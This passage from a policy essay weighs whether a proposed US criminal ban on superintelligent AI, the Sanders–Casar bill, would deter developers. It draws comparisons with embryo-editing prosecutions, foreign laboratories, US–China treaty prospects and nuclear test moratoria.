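Renting out chips doesn't clearly fall under any of the acts that the Sanders–Casar bill forbids, so prosecutors would probably have to charge a cloud company with aiding the crime. They would generally have to prove that the company knew what the customer was doing, and a company that asks no questions may not know. Requiring cloud companies to see a customer's licence before renting out more than a certain amount of computing would remove that excuse.

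Some suppliers are also investors. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI. If one of those developers broke the law, a cloud company that reported it would lose a customer and part of its investment, so regulators would be unwise to rely on such suppliers to report violations.

### Small groups with rich backers

A handful of researchers can raise enough money for a large training run. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and within a year it had raised about $3 billion without a product on sale. That would buy 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, more than three times the number a 10²⁶ run needs. Safe Superintelligence is a lawful company and has given no sign that it would break a ban, so its example shows only that investors will fund this kind of project.

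A founder who believes that superintelligence will transform the world may be nearly impossible to deter because, in Becker's terms, the expected gain from success outweighs almost any prison sentence. The founder may also expect success to bring enough power or public gratitude to make prosecution unlikely, so the threat of prison would matter only if the project failed.

Investors are easier to deter. They usually have other businesses and could put the same money into something legal with little regret. The bill's ban on funding is therefore one of its more useful parts, particularly if investors have to find out what a company intends to train before they fund it.

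### He Jiankui and the embryo editors

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui is a rare example of a scientist who went to prison for a forbidden experiment. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. China had no law making embryo editing a crime at the time, so the court convicted all three of practising medicine without a licence. In 2021 a new law made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

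No one has since announced the birth of another child from an edited embryo, apart from a third baby from the same experiment. Other explanations for this are at least as good as deterrence. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and the technique could injure a child. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but the health ministry called it premature and he did not go ahead. That was before the Chinese court sentenced anyone. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a company can't get permission.

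Research on editing human embryos has continued. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage in June 2026. He Jiankui set up a new laboratory after leaving prison in 2022, and in 2023 he proposed more work on embryos, this time without a pregnancy. He seems to have learned what the law allowed and stayed within it.

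Investors have not been deterred either. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report. Two other start-ups closed within about a year, but neither because of a prosecution. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and the founders of Manhattan Genomics fell out over where to operate. One of those founders, Cathy Tie, started another embryo-editing company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. It works on cells in New York and aims to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes outweigh the risks, according to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

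These companies have not taken the forbidden step so far, which is an encouraging sign for a law with a clear line. But the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked at countries where embryo editing is legal, including the United Arab Emirates. If an edited baby is born there, the American and Chinese rules will only have moved the experiment abroad.

An embryo editor can do years of lawful research and attract funding before reaching the illegal step of implantation. Under an AI ban, the illegal step is the training run, which comes before the developer has a model to show investors, so illegal AI projects should be harder to finance. But a successful model could earn billions of dollars within months, whereas nobody has yet made much money from edited embryos.

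### Foreign laboratories and governments

A laboratory in a country without a ban does not have to obey an American one, so the threat of an American prison sentence would deter it as little as it deters a ransomware gang in Russia. The United States can still restrict the laboratory's access to chips, rented computing and American customers, but those restrictions work whether or not American developers face prison.

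Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months at the start of December 2026. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The real gap is probably larger, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

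Even if Chinese laboratories are three months behind, they could take longer than that to reach the next level after the Americans stopped. Following is easier than leading because a follower knows which methods worked and can train on a rival's answers. If American companies stopped releasing better models, their followers would lose that help, but nobody knows how much they would slow down.

Governments are the developers least likely to fear a criminal law, because they decide whom to prosecute. An American contractor working on a secret federal project would expect the government to authorise the work, and the president could pardon anyone involved. Some advisers want the United States to keep the option of such a project. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, summarises advice from the research organisation RAND that the country preserve its ability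 to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage" during any transition to superintelligence. RAND also recommends building the technology to verify international agreements.

Treaties bind governments only if someone can check whether they comply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its germ-warfare programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors defected in 1989.

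### Would a national ban hand the lead to China?

Gary Marcus predicts that the permanent, unilateral ban in the Sanders–Casar bill would leave the United States behind. He also calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to test AI systems against human ability, and says this would "leave room for authoritarians to play games with the rules". A government that wanted to continue development could choose tests that its own systems failed. ITIF adds that a ban would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks", because the dangerous system could still come from somewhere else.

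The sponsors answer that they don't intend to act alone for long. Sanders and Casar combine the domestic ban with international agreements and export controls, and Sanders has urged President Trump to negotiate limits with Chinese President Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call. Representative Khanna also wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

MIRI, which wants a global halt, agrees with Marcus about the numbers. Scher and colleagues think if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. But a lead of a few months is also too short to help the Americans much. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, Scher argued that racing ahead of China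 would give American companies only a couple of months to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The MIRI draft would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition with an executive council. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs of 10²² or more. It would also restrict research into more efficient methods, since developers could otherwise use them to offset the limits on computing power. Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips, then economic sanctions, and ultimately other action to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their work. At that point the treaty would depend on force between states, and prison would matter mainly for enforcing it inside each member country.

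The main uncertainty is whether China would join a treaty. Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity (Miotti, 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). That is true, but to join, governments would also have to believe that the AI in question could do this and that the other side would stop building it.

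The US and China have moved somewhat toward cooperating on AI limits. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November, after meeting Xi, that the two would "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Four days before the press reported the meeting's aftermath, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. But guardrails are far from a ban, the journal did not call for slowing down, China's official record of the meeting gave few details, and the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully.

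A country that stops first may persuade others to follow, or it may fall behind. The history of nuclear testing includes both outcomes. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Americans kept testing and the Soviets resumed in February 1987. The Soviets stopped again in October 1991, Congress imposed an American moratorium a year later, and most countries signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996. The second attempt probably succeeded because the Cold War was ending. Relations between the United States and China are now much less friendly than US-Soviet relations were in 1991.

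American policy may also make a treaty with China harder to reach. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it thinks a treaty will be necessary (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Export controls on chips are one of China's main grievances, but without them the United States would lose its lead even faster if it paused.

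Theft complicates the competitive argument. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). If he is right, some American progress also helps China, and stopping it would set the United States back less than it seems.

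Marcus has the stronger argument about a permanent ban that no other country joins. The case for a temporary ban is stronger, particularly if Congress makes its extension depend on other countries joining. For example, the ban could last for a year and continue only if the president certified that China had accepted comparable limits and inspections. American developers would then know that they weren't giving up the lead indefinitely, and China would have a reason to negotiate before the year ended.

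### Is it enough to deter most developers?

For most crimes, a law that stops nine in ten offenders is a great success. But if a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, stopping nine in ten developers might not prevent that, because the tenth could still build one.

If ten developers can build such a system and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking the ban, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Harsher enforcement that halved each developer's chance to 5 per cent would lower the overall chance to 40 per cent. Having only three capable developers, each still with a 10 per cent chance, would lower it to 27 per cent. Reducing the number of capable developers can therefore help more than deterring each one, which is a reason to control chips as well as threaten prison.

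The main reply is that a lone violator would take longer. Someone with 1 per cent of a leading company's computing power can't train what that company could train today. They would have to wait about four years if methods become three times as efficient each year, or two years if methods become ten times as efficient each year. A ban should lengthen the wait, because the leading companies would no longer be spending billions of dollars on finding better methods. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

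Isolation would add to the delay. An unlicensed developer couldn't sell its product openly, recruit in public or ask Nvidia for technical help. Its engineers would have to solve problems without the conferences and published papers that speed up everyone else's work. Investigators could also concentrate on fewer suspects.

The value of the delay depends largely on how people use it. Governments could negotiate a treaty, and researchers could work on controlling AI, as long as the ban did not make their experiments illegal. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want to be ready for one that lasts decades. People who expect the safety problem to be fairly easy should value even a two-year delay highly, while those who think it nearly impossible will value it mainly for the two extra years of life.

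A ban could make the violator more dangerous. The developers who obey are likely to be the more careful ones, so the first superintelligent system might come from someone who is reckless, secretive and unable to ask outside experts for help. Defenders could also be weaker. The Sanders–Casar bill would make a model that is good at hacking illegal even for a company that used it to find and fix security flaws, while a violator would ignore the ban.

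That risk is greater the closer the violator is to the leaders. Working in isolation would barely delay a large company that secretly defied the ban, or a government with its own data centres. It could delay a start-up with borrowed chips long enough for the authorities to find it. Scher and colleagues point out that a country that kept its chips could break out of a treaty quickly, whereas one that had dismantled its chips and factories might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Their draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on inspectors to notice a violation in time.
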